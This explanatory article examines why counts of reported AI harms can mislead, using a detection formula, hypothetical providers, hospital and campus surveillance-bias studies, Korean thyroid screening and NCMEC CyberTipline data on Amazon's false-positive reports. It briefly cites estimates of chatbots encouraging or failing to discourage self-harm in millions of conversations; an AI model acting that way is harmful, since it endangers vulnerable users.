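# Why AI providers that look hardest for harm can appear to have the most

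## What a count of reported harms measures

AI providers are companies that offer artificial intelligence systems, such as chatbots and image generators, to the public. People sometimes come to harm through these systems, or use them to harm others, and several kinds of organisation count the cases. A provider may publish how many accounts it banned for fraud, a hotline may publish how many reports of child abuse each company sent in, and researchers collect cases from the news. These counts include only the cases that someone found and recorded, so the provider with the highest count is not necessarily the most dangerous.

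A provider can report only the harm it notices, and a provider that searches hard notices more, so a count of reported harms can rank providers in the wrong order. US companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation that they become aware of to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) explains that the law doesn't require companies to look for this material, so the volume of reports varies greatly between them. NCMEC's *2022 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* notes that one company's numbers may be higher because it makes robust efforts to find and remove abusive content. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI came from Amazon, which had detected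 possible child sexual abuse material in AI training data.

### The arithmetic behind a count

Any raw count of AI incidents mixes together at least three things, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. It helps to split noticing from reporting and to allow for mistakes. The count to expect from a provider is then:

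expected count = exposure × harm rate × sensitivity × share of detected cases reported + false positives

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, measured in users, conversations, images or, for a self-driving car, miles. The *harm rate* is how often harm occurs per unit of that use, whether or not anyone notices. The true number of harms is exposure multiplied by the harm rate, and exposure can rise while the harm rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in roughly 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. Harmful conversations therefore rose by two thirds while the harm rate fell from about 60% to about 33%. The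 levels are rough because the estimate applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. On these estimates, it would be wrong to conclude from the rise in harmful conversations alone that chatbots had become riskier to talk to.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real harms that a detection method finds. It depends on *detection effort*, which is everything a provider does to find harm: automatic scanning, classifiers (programs that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless), staff review, and buttons for users to report harm. A provider that does none of this has a sensitivity close to zero and will report almost no harms.

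Providers don't report all the harm they find, because staff deal with some cases quietly or no rule requires a report. When the rules change, the count can rise sharply. In the US, the REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children in the same way as CSAM, and reports of trafficking rose 323% between 2024 and 2025. NCMEC describes the new figures as a more realistic reflection of the volume of trafficking online. Some of the rise may be new crime, but the earlier count is a poor baseline for judging how much, because it started from almost no reporting.

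The last term in the formula is the number of *false positives*, harmless cases that the provider flags as harmful. It depends on the detection method's *specificity*, the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Because nearly all use of a large AI service is harmless, even a method with a specificity just below 100% can produce many false positives.

### Providers A and B

Two hypothetical AI providers each handle 10 million conversations a year and report every harm they find. Provider A has a safer product and better detection than Provider B.

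| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Real harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Harms found and reported | 900 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 7.5% |
| Harms missed | 100 | 1,850 |

Company A published a count of 900 harms and company B a count of 150. A's count is six times B's, although A has half the harm. Both figures are accurate counts of what each company found, but B's leaves out the 1,850 harms it missed.

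Now suppose A adds an automatic filter. The filter catches no harm that A had missed, and it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in every 10,000, which is a specificity of 99.99%. A has 9,999,000 harmless conversations, so the filter adds about 1,000 false alarms. If A reports them all, its count rises to 1,900, nearly thirteen times B's, and only 47% of those reports (900 out of 1,900) concern a real harm. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives its formula as true positives divided by all positives. For a rare harm, it can be low even when the test is very good. Staff at A could remove the false alarms by reading every flagged conversation, but that costs money and takes some of them away from looking for the 100 harms that A still misses.

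An analyst who knew A's sensitivity and specificity could undo the damage. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard method, which dates from 1978. The share of cases that test positive equals

sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

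A's observed rate is 1,900 in 10 million, or 0.00019. Subtracting 0.0001 for false alarms and dividing by 0.8999 gives 0.0001, the correct rate of one harm in 10,000 conversations. The same calculation for B, with a sensitivity of 7.5% and no false alarms, recovers its 2,000 harms.

The correction needs very exact inputs. If the analyst believed that A's specificity was 99.995% instead of 99.99%, the estimate would rise from 1,000 harms to about 1,560. At 99.98%, it would fall below zero, which would at least reveal the mistake. Edwards and colleagues give an example from an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people. Sensitivity and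 specificity have to come from validation data, a set of cases whose true status is known from a better method. Without such data for both A and B, outsiders have little more than the two counts to compare.

### When the ranking flips

Leave the false alarms aside for a moment. If exposure is equal and both companies report all they find, the safer provider has the higher count whenever

A's sensitivity ÷ B's sensitivity > B's harm rate ÷ A's harm rate

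The ranking flips when the ratio of A's sensitivity to B's exceeds the ratio of B's harm rate to A's. Here A's sensitivity is 12 times B's (90% against 7.5%) and B's harm rate is only twice A's, so the ranking flips. B would have to find more than 45% of its harms, or over 900 of the 2,000, for its count to overtake A's. Where exposure or the share reported also differs, the A-to-B ratio of each multiplies the sensitivity ratio.

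The condition also limits how badly a ranking can mislead, because no provider can find more than 100% of its harms. If B found half of its own, A's sensitivity could be at most twice B's, and the ranking could flip only if B's harm rate were less than double A's. Counts from providers that all search well are therefore decent evidence about large differences in harm. If some provider may be finding only one harm in thirteen, or one in a thousand, the ranking could flip even when the difference in harm is large.

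False alarms alone can reverse the ranking. If A detected harm as poorly as B does, it would find only 75 of its 1,000 harms. With the filter's 1,000 false alarms added, A would still report about 1,075 cases to B's 150.

### Why counts alone cannot separate harm from detection

Collecting data from more years or more providers would not solve this problem. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) sets out a simple model of it. The true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of separate events, with an average of λ. Each event enters the records with probability p, independently of the others. The recorded count then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ × p. The data depend only on this product, so every pair of λ and p with the same product fits equally well.

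B's 150 reports fit 2,000 harms at a sensitivity of 7.5%, but they fit 150 harms at 100% or 15,000 at 1% equally well. This uncertainty is much larger than the variation due to chance, since in this model a count that averages 150 will typically differ from that average by about 12 in a given year. Ten more years of data would estimate the average count more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish 150 harms from 15,000. Starting from deliberately neutral assumptions about λ and p doesn't solve the problem either. Earlier work that Bradshaw and Blei cite shows that some standard choices of this kind produce an infinite estimate of the true number of events, because any count is compatible with almost everything having gone unrecorded.

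Federal law requires US colleges to publish the number of sexual assaults reported to them each year. Of the 11,369 yearly records that Bradshaw and Blei analysed, 42% listed no assaults, including some from schools with as many as 36,000 students. The national total of reported assaults grew by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. That could mean more assaults or more students willing to report them, and the two call for opposite reactions. Bradshaw and Blei used a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police, and concluded that reporting rates had probably risen. Their conclusion depends on that survey, because there is no complete record of campus assaults to check it against.

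Knowing more about each provider does not necessarily solve the problem either. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), whose examples include tuberculosis in Brazil, warns that its model cannot by itself distinguish a characteristic associated with more disease from one associated with better recording of it. If AI providers with many teenage users reported more harm, that might be because teenagers come to harm more often or because those providers watch more closely.

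Comparing a provider with itself over time partly avoids this problem. If A's sensitivity and reporting rules stay fixed for two years, they cancel, and the ratio of the two years' counts reflects the ratio of true harms (false alarms aside). Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to levels. But a provider that takes harm seriously will keep improving its detection, so its sensitivity won't stay fixed.

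### When finding harm also reduces it

So far the harm rate and the sensitivity have been treated as separate quantities, but greater sensitivity can lower the harm rate. A provider that finds a user running a fraud scheme will usually ban the account, which prevents the fraud the user would have committed through it the next month. Other would-be offenders may hear of the bans and stay away.

A and B could be the same company a year apart. In the first year it has 2,000 harms and finds 150. It then invests in detection and bans the people it catches. In the second year it has 1,000 harms and finds 900. Its count has risen sixfold while its harm has halved, and the same effort caused both changes. If the bans eventually reduce harms to 100 a year and the company still finds 90% of them, it will report 90 cases, fewer than the 150 it reported before it invested in detection.

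This rise and fall is a general pattern in the economics of law enforcement. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) models a population of potential offenders who know their chance of getting caught and offend less as it rises. In the simplest version of the model, with 1,000 potential offenders, a 20% chance of detection leaves 800 people offending, of whom 160 get caught. An 80% chance leaves 200 offending, and again 160 get caught. An outsider who sees only the 160 cannot distinguish a strict monitor from a lax one, even though four times as many people offend under the lax one. If the outsider pays the monitor by the number caught, and the monitor has no personal stake in reducing crime, the monitor will choose the lax policy because it is cheaper.

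This applies to AI when somebody intends the harm and can be deterred, as with fraud and the production of abusive images. It applies less well when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a person in distress, because there is no offender to ban. Detection can still reduce that sort of harm if the provider uses the cases it finds to retrain the model, but the reduction may take months to appear.

### Surveillance bias and the dark figure

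Doctors and criminologists faced this problem long before AI companies did. *Surveillance bias* is a difference in recorded harm caused by a difference in how hard people looked. In a definition that appears in HealthExec's *JAMA commentary*, the physicians Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost describe it as "the more you look, the more you find". For example, hospitals that scan more patients for blood clots find more clots and so score worse on a common measure of quality. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (2013) examines this effect.

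According to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics*, critics had objected by the end of the nineteenth century that court and prison statistics left out much of the crime in a community. Criminologists came to call the offences missing from official records the *dark figure*. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, described two camps. "Realists" wanted data that captured as much of the real crime as possible, while "institutionalists" held that crime has a valid meaning only in terms of society's organised response to it. Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963) had made a strong case for the institutionalist view in *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics*. They argued that because particular organisations compile the figures, an explanation of a crime rate has to start from what those organisations do.

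Wheeler's *Criminal Statistics* (1967) treats a crime rate as the joint product of offenders, citizens who may or may not call the police, and the police themselves. Its best example is Los Angeles, which had a high rate of recorded offences. The statistician Ronald Beattie had argued that the city's people were no more lawless than others, and that the rate was high because the police department was unusually efficient and dedicated.

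That may have been true, but any police chief with a lot of crime would like to believe it, and AI providers can make the same excuse. A high count doesn't prove that a provider is diligent, just as it doesn't prove that its product is dangerous. If B had 12,000 harms instead of 2,000 and still found only 7.5% of them, it would report 900 cases, as many as A, despite having twelve times the harm. B could then present the 900 as proof of vigilance. A high count can also include reports that help nobody. The Washington Times (2026) notes that CyberTipline reports that lack a location or a suspect can be close to useless, and false positives waste investigators' time.

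Even a direct measure of effort, such as the number of moderators or police officers, doesn't show whether a high count reflects more searching or more harm. Wheeler cites a British study which found that towns with more police per head also recorded more offences, but acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate. More officers may record more of the crime that occurs, but a town may also hire more officers because it has more crime. Similarly, an AI provider may have a large safety team because its product causes a lot of harm.

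Biderman and Reiss concluded from the dispute that the main question about any new way of uncovering hidden crime is which crimes it tends to pick out, more than how many. This applies to A's 90% as much as to B's 7.5%. A button for reporting abuse will bring in cases where the user is the victim and knows it, but hardly any where the user is committing fraud. A keyword scan catches people who write plainly and misses those who have learned to use code words. The 100 harms that A fails to find are therefore unlikely to be a random tenth of the total, and they may well include those caused by the most careful offenders.

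## Studies of hospitals and colleges that looked harder

Hospitals provide the best evidence that looking harder for harm changes how much is recorded, because they publish complication rates and differ widely in how often they test for complications. Most of the research concerns blood clots after surgery or injury. A clot usually forms in a deep vein of the leg, where it may cause no symptoms but an ultrasound scan can find it. It becomes dangerous if it breaks loose and blocks an artery in the lungs (a pulmonary embolism).

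### Blood clots after surgery

Haut and Pronovost argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2011 that surveillance bias affects reported clot rates. Clark (2011), in *Pronovost*, reported their warning that the bias could make it unfair to pay hospitals by results. The bias can also work in a hospital's favor. *Surveillance bias and public reporting* (2011), a post on a blog about hospital infections, points out that some hospitals probably earn good ratings by searching badly for harm.

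In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (2013), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues tested the argument on 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals. They used claims to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, for patients who had one of 11 major operations. They divided the hospitals into quarters by how often each scanned for clots, and adjusted the clot rates for differences in patients' risk. Per 1,000 discharges, the quarter that scanned least ran 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most ran 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

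So with five times the scanning, doctors found 2.7 times as many clots. The yield fell from roughly one clot for every 6 scans to one for every 12, which makes sense if doctors scan the most worrying patients first.

The figures on prevention make it less likely that some hospitals did more scans simply because their patients had more clots. Hospitals in the top quarter for accreditations and other marks of quality gave the recommended preventive treatment more often than those in the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), yet they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). If recorded clots measured the quality of care, the better hospitals should have had fewer. The difference in preventive treatment was small, though, and across all hospitals preventive treatment explained only about 4% of the variation in clot rates.

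Skeptics objected that the data came from billing codes, which hospitals write to get paid and which describe a patient's condition crudely. If the hospitals that scan most also treat the sickest patients, and the codes miss this, a real difference in clots would look like surveillance bias. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) responded in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* with clinical data from 208 hospitals, gathered by the American College of Surgeons to measure surgical quality. Clot rates still rose with scanning, from 1.13% of patients in the quarter of hospitals that scanned least to 1.92% in the quarter that scanned most. No other hospital characteristic they examined was significantly associated with the clot rate.

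The reply is good, but the difference shrank from 2.7 times to 1.7 times. The two studies cover different sets of hospitals, so the comparison is loose, but some of the original gap may have been an artefact of billing. Better records can't remove surveillance bias, because a reviewer who reads a patient's whole chart will still find no clot if nobody ordered a scan.

Other studies mostly agree. *Does Surveillance Bias Influence the Validity of Measures of Inpatient Complications?* (Chan, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) reviews ten studies of clots, and in nine of them more scanning went with more diagnoses. A 2026 review, *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, compares scanning schedules. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they scanned only those with a clinical reason for it, in 15.1% when they scanned on the seventh day, and in 20.7% when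 they scanned twice a week. The two higher figures each come from a single group of patients, so the direction of the increase is more reliable than its size.

*Venous thromboembolic disease in trauma* (2011) is one exception. It compares 998 injured patients from the year before and the year after a hospital adopted routine scanning. Scans rose nearly fivefold, but the number of clots found did not change significantly. A study of that size could miss a moderate increase, and doctors there may already have been finding most of the clots.

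### Whether the extra clots mattered

If the additional clots are dangerous, hospitals that find and treat them should see fewer patients come to harm later. *Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015) looks for that benefit among 25,975 surgical patients at 79 US Veterans Affairs hospitals. Hospitals that tested more found more clots during the stay (a correlation of 0.33), but between discharge and 30 days after surgery, their patients had about as many clots as patients at other hospitals (a correlation of 0.03).

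The extra clots could still have been harmful. Only 114 patients in the whole study had a clot after discharge, fewer than two per hospital, so few that the study could have missed a real benefit from more testing. Hospitals with more clots during the stay also had more after discharge, which suggests that some of them really did have more clots and tested more because of it.

It is better to compare hospitals' scanning policies than their number of scans, because a policy doesn't depend on each patient's symptoms. *Determining the magnitude of surveillance bias* (Shackford, Cipolle and colleagues, 2016) compared two US trauma centres whose patients had similar injuries and a similar risk of clots. One routinely scanned patients repeatedly, while the other scanned only those with symptoms. The odds of a leg-clot diagnosis were 5.3 times higher at the centre with routine scans. Pulmonary embolism,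 the complication that scanning is supposed to prevent, affected 0.4% of patients at both centres.

The difference in leg clots is large enough to take seriously even with only two hospitals. The equal rates of lung clots are much weaker evidence, because 0.4% is about three patients at one hospital and two at the other.

### An infection ranking that reversed

None of the clot studies shows a safer hospital ranking below a more dangerous one, which is what happens to the invented Provider A. The nearest real case concerns infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in a large vein to deliver drugs. *Quality of traditional surveillance for public reporting of nosocomial bloodstream infection rates* (Lin, Hota and colleagues, 2010) examined 20 intensive care units at four US medical centres. Infection-control staff at each centre, who did not know about the study, counted infections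 as they usually did, using a national definition. The researchers then counted infections at all four centres with a computer algorithm that adapted the same definition.

The median rate was 3.3 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use by the staff's count and 9.0 by the algorithm's. The centre that looked safest in the staff's published figures, at 2.4, had the highest rate by the algorithm's count, 12.6.

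The algorithm may also mistakenly attribute an infection to the central line when a person reading the chart would trace it to something else, and this could account for part of the threefold gap. But such mistakes could produce the reversal by themselves only if they fell mainly on one centre. At two of the centres, the staff's rates followed the algorithm's fairly closely (correlations of 0.83 and 0.76), while at another the two were almost unrelated (0.10). All four centres had the same written definition, so a shared definition doesn't guarantee comparable counts.

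### Incident reports from English hospitals

A hospital can also learn about harm from its staff, much as an AI provider can learn about it from users who press a report button. Since 2003, a national database in England has collected staff reports of any event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. By 2013 it was receiving more than a million reports a year from general hospitals, and the regulator was using each hospital's reporting rate to assess its safety.

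In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) concluded that the reports should not be used this way. Hospitals' reporting rates for 2011 had practically no correlation (−0.01) with their death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were, and little with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). But reporting rates were higher where staff said that the hospital encouraged reporting (0.26) and told them what had changed as a result (0.20), and lower where staff said that it punished the people involved in incidents.

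Two questions in the staff survey come close to separating harm from reporting. Hospitals where more employees said they had *reported* an incident in the past month had higher reporting rates (a correlation of 0.18). For employees who said they had *seen* an incident, the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The data cover fewer than 150 hospital organisations, so the difference between the two correlations could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the database measured willingness to report more than it measured danger.

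All these correlations are weak, and a hospital's death rate is a poor measure of safety because most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. The reports could therefore contain safety information that this comparison missed. A more serious problem is that few incidents reach the database. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier check against patients' case notes, which found that the system had captured only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. If a hospital reporting 5% of these errors persuaded its staff to report 10%, its count would double without any change in its care.

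### Colleges under audit

Hospitals differ in many ways besides how hard they look for harm, which makes them difficult to compare. Audits of US colleges avoid some of this difficulty because they show the same institution under light and heavy scrutiny. The Department of Education occasionally checks the sexual-assault figures that colleges have to publish. Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor, studied 31 universities with at least 10,000 students that the department had audited between 2001 and 2012. According to the abstract in PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention?* (2015), recorded sexual assaults rose by about 44% during the audits, then fell back to about their earlier level, even at universities that had paid a fine. Aggravated assault, robbery and burglary showed no statistically significant change.

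Yung concluded that universities normally undercount sexual assaults. On this reading, the audits changed what administrators did with complaints they had already received. In the formula for the expected count, the share of detected cases that were reported rose, while sensitivity did not change. The 44% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many assaults the universities never heard about.

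Students might also have reported more assaults because an audit was under way. Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don't Tell the Full Story* gives Yung's answer that hardly anyone knew about the audits, since a search of a large news database found only 17 reports on them from before 2009. His answer doesn't apply to Pennsylvania State University, where heavy publicity may well have led more victims to come forward. The university's recorded rate rose 14-fold during an investigation that followed revelations about Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach.

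The way universities are chosen for audit is a harder problem. According to the University of Kansas' *Professor* (2015), a news release about the study, the department audits some at random and others after a particular event on campus. If an unusually bad year triggers an audit, recorded assaults will be high during the audit and lower afterwards even if nobody changes how they count. The steady figures for other crimes only partly rule this out, because a university can have a cluster of sexual assaults without a cluster of burglaries. Looking only at the random audits would help, but too few of the 31 universities may have been audited at random.

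### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

One way to check whether a rising count reflects rising harm is to compare it with an outcome that is recorded no matter how hard anyone looks for harm. Medical researchers usually use death. The best-known example is thyroid cancer in South Korea, the subject of *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014).

South Korea started a national cancer-screening programme in 1999. It didn't include the thyroid, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and offered to check it for an extra $30 to $50. The rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis rose 15-fold over about two decades, while the death rate stayed flat. In an interview in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, Welch explained why the flat death rate suggests that the rise came from screening rather than a real epidemic. If screening had been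 saving lives, deaths would have fallen, or at least risen more slowly as the epidemic spread. A real epidemic without effective treatment would have increased deaths. Better treatment could have offset a real epidemic almost exactly, but that would be quite a coincidence, and treatment hadn't improved much.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, looked at how doctors had found the tumours. They read the medical records of 5,796 patients, sampled from the national cancer registry for 1999, 2005 and 2008. Tumours smaller than 20 millimetres accounted for 94.4% of the increase in diagnoses. The share of tumours that doctors found through screening grew from 15% to 56%, while cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly increased. Park and colleagues acknowledge that in the United States large tumours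 had also become more common, which better detection doesn't fully explain.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared age-adjusted figures for rich and poor Koreans in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*.

| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Had thyroid screening in the previous two years (survey, mid-2012 to mid-2014) | 12.0% | 26.1% |
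| New diagnoses per 100,000 people (2012) | 84.8 | 148.3 |
| Thyroid cancer deaths per 100,000 people a year (2011–2015) | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Rich Koreans were diagnosed with thyroid cancer much more often than poorer Koreans but died of it less often, so their diagnosis rate was a misleading measure of their risk. For lung cancer and stroke, which doctors are less likely to overdiagnose, the rich had fewer cases and fewer deaths. Korean doctors began to warn publicly about unnecessary thyroid screening in 2014, and by 2015 the national rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis had fallen to 63.5 per 100,000, from a peak of 115.0 in 2012. Deaths from thyroid cancer stayed between about 300 and 400 a year throughout.

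The extra diagnoses were correct, but most of the tumours would never have caused symptoms. Among more than 15,000 patients, surgery left 11% with a hormone deficiency and 2% with a paralysed vocal cord. An AI provider that searches harder may likewise find violations that are real but trivial, and each will add as much to its count as a serious one.

Even death rates can mislead if they are calculated among diagnosed patients instead of the whole population. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used diagnosed patients in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. The rate fell from 1.94 deaths per 1,000 patient-years for people diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues worry that doctors had begun to miss dangerous cancers. That is possible, but a decline in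 screening would also be expected to raise the rate, because it removes harmless cases from the denominator while the deaths remain. The most recent patients also had the shortest follow-up, which gives extra weight to people whose cancer was already advanced when doctors found it. In the population as a whole, the death rate kept falling after diagnoses dropped.

Dividing the number of serious cases at an AI provider by the total it flagged is misleading in the same way. A provider that searches widely will flag many minor cases, so its cases will appear mild regardless of how much harm its users experience.

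### Which AI harms have an outcome that is hard to miss

An outcome can be used to check an AI provider's count in this way only if somebody other than the provider records it nearly every time and the record shows which AI system was involved. Deaths in self-driving car crashes come closest to meeting both conditions. Police investigate a fatal crash whether or not the car's maker was monitoring it, and the make of the car is obvious.

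Suicide meets only the first condition. Officials record almost every death, but death certificates don't record chatbot use, and a link usually emerges only if relatives or investigators read the person's messages. Suicide has so many other causes that even a large effect from one company's product would be hard to see in national figures. Fraud is harder to track, because many victims never tell anyone, and those who do may not know that the caller's voice was synthetic. With abusive images, there is often no later event to count, because an image can sit on a private computer for years without anyone else knowing it exists.

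Serious outcomes are also rare, which makes their counts noisy. Suppose one in every 100 harms at Providers A and B led to a hospital admission, and the hospital always identified the provider. A, with 1,000 harms, would average 10 admissions a year, and B, with 2,000, would average 20. These averages rank the providers correctly, unlike their published counts of 900 and 150. But in about one year in 25, A would have at least as many admissions as B by chance alone. If only one harm in 1,000 led to an admission, the averages would be 1 and 2, and an outsider could learn very little from a single year.

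### What these designs can establish without randomisation

Researchers did not randomly assign the extra scrutiny in any of the hospital, college or thyroid studies above. Patients with symptoms get more scans, as Chan and colleagues point out, and hospitals with many clots may respond by scanning more. Johnson, Koganti and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptomatic Trauma Patients Screened for Venous Thromboembolism Have a Higher Risk Profile*, also mention that some hospitals discourage scanning because it raises their published rates. So we can't attribute the 2.7-fold difference between hospitals to scanning alone.

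Trials of screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, did randomise how hard doctors looked. *Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation in adults* (Mansour, Hussein and Foda, 2026) reviews this screening. In LOOP, a Danish trial, doctors implanted a heart monitor in 1,501 older people and gave 4,503 others their usual care. They found the irregular heartbeat in 31.8% of people with the monitor and 12.2% of the rest. Because chance decided who got a monitor, the two groups should have had about the same amount of disease, so looking harder must explain nearly all of the difference.

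Looking harder raises the count only if it finds cases that were being missed. In VITAL-AF, a US trial with 30,715 participants, a quick check at clinic visits did not significantly increase detection.

The randomised evidence is less settled on whether looking harder prevents harm. In LOOP, 4.5% of people with the monitor had a stroke or a similar blockage, against 5.6% of the others, a result compatible with anything from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase. For blood clots, a randomised trial by Kay, Morris and colleagues (2021, in a trial listing on Syfrah) found that injured patients who had routine scans suffered fewer pulmonary emboli, whereas the comparison of two trauma centres had found no such benefit. Observational studies therefore seem more reliable on whether scrutiny raises the count than on whether it prevents harm.

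These studies also don't provide a correction factor for AI companies. The hospitals used similar scanners to look for a condition with an agreed definition, while AI providers differ in their tools and in what they call a violation. A provider could measure how closer review affects its own count by applying it to a random half of its conversations. Both halves would contain about the same amount of harm, so a large difference between their counts would have to come from the closer review.

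## Reports to the child-exploitation hotline

Each year, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) publishes the number of reports each AI company sent to its CyberTipline. These counts are the closest thing AI companies have to a hospital's published infection rate. More than 99% of Amazon's 1.1 million AI-related reports for 2025 turned out to be mistakes.

### How a report reaches the hotline

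A report often starts with an automatic match. The company's software computes a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, for each image and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have confirmed as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCMEC shares a list of 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that have chosen to use it. Hash matching finds only copies of known images, so some companies add a classifier to detect new ones. Other cases come from staff or users who press a report button.

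A company must report an apparent crime once it has actual knowledge of it, and the law requires little else. Staca Shehan, an NCMEC vice-president, told a Senate subcommittee that companies don't have to remove the material after someone reports it, or send prompt or complete information (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026). Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley (2026) quotes an earlier NCMEC statement that no legal rule specifies what a report must contain.

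Of the terms in the formula for the expected count, the law governs the share of detected cases that a company reports. It doesn't require companies to search, so it leaves sensitivity up to them. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but only about 300 filed a report in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. Many of the companies that filed no reports may have had nothing to find, but the counts alone can't distinguish them from companies that didn't look.

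NCMEC classes a report as a *referral* if police could act on it, which usually means it includes details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It classes a report as *informational* if it has too little information or contains viral images that many people have already reported. In 2025, more than 10% of company reports had too little information to work out where the offence took place.

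The reporting form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI", and most public statistics on AI and child abuse depend on it. According to the form's technical documentation, a tick means that the company believes the file contains AI-generated content. Companies use it much more loosely, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. They may tick it for a new abusive image made with AI, but also for a written request that produced no image, an existing image that a user uploaded to a chatbot, or an existing image found in a model's training data. A company can explain which it means in a free-text field, but it doesn't have to.

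### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in the whole of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and OpenAI about 75,000, which leaves some 30,000 for everyone else. (Grassley gives a lower total for the same six months, 440,419, which would make Amazon's share larger still.)

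The newspaper's headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Anyone who read the figures this way would also have concluded that Amazon's AI products were producing an enormous number of abusive images, about five times as many as OpenAI's.

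Bloomberg journalists found in January 2026 that the reports came from Amazon's scans of data from outside sources, including the public web, before it trained its models on that data (*Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, as published in Malaysia by The Star). An automatic tool compared the files with known abuse images, and Amazon removed the matches. A spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material and that Amazon knew of no case in which its models had produced abuse material.

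Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day. She pointed out that at least 78% of the reports with a ticked box in early 2025 had involved no AI-generated abuse images, and asked NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with options that state what part AI had played. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recalls that she and her colleagues had warned about the ambiguity in a report the previous May. NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding its systems to allow more detail, but that the quality of reports would always depend on the information companies chose to include; Amazon, for example, had included neither the file nor its hash.

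Pfefferkorn was wrong to assume in the letter that Amazon had at least found 380,000 real abuse images. The spokesperson had also told Bloomberg that Amazon deliberately set the tool's threshold low, which "yields a high percentage of false positives". Matching tools can accept near matches so that they still catch cropped or resized images, but looser matching flags more innocent pictures. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the problem only a week earlier.

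Amazon (2026) gave the full figures in a letter to Grassley on 22 April. In 2025 it had reported 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM in its training data. Its staff reviewed them, confirmed 4,376, and judged the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) to be false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. Over nine months, the accepted explanation of Amazon's reports had changed from AI-generated abuse images to real abuse images, and then to pictures that were almost all harmless.

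The tool may have been reasonably good at recognising harmless pictures. In its yearly report on CSAM, Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,800 harmless items, a specificity of more than 99.9%. Yet only one flag in 251 was correct, because real abuse images were rare in the data. Provider A's filter in the earlier example had the same problem, but about half of A's reports still concerned a real harm.

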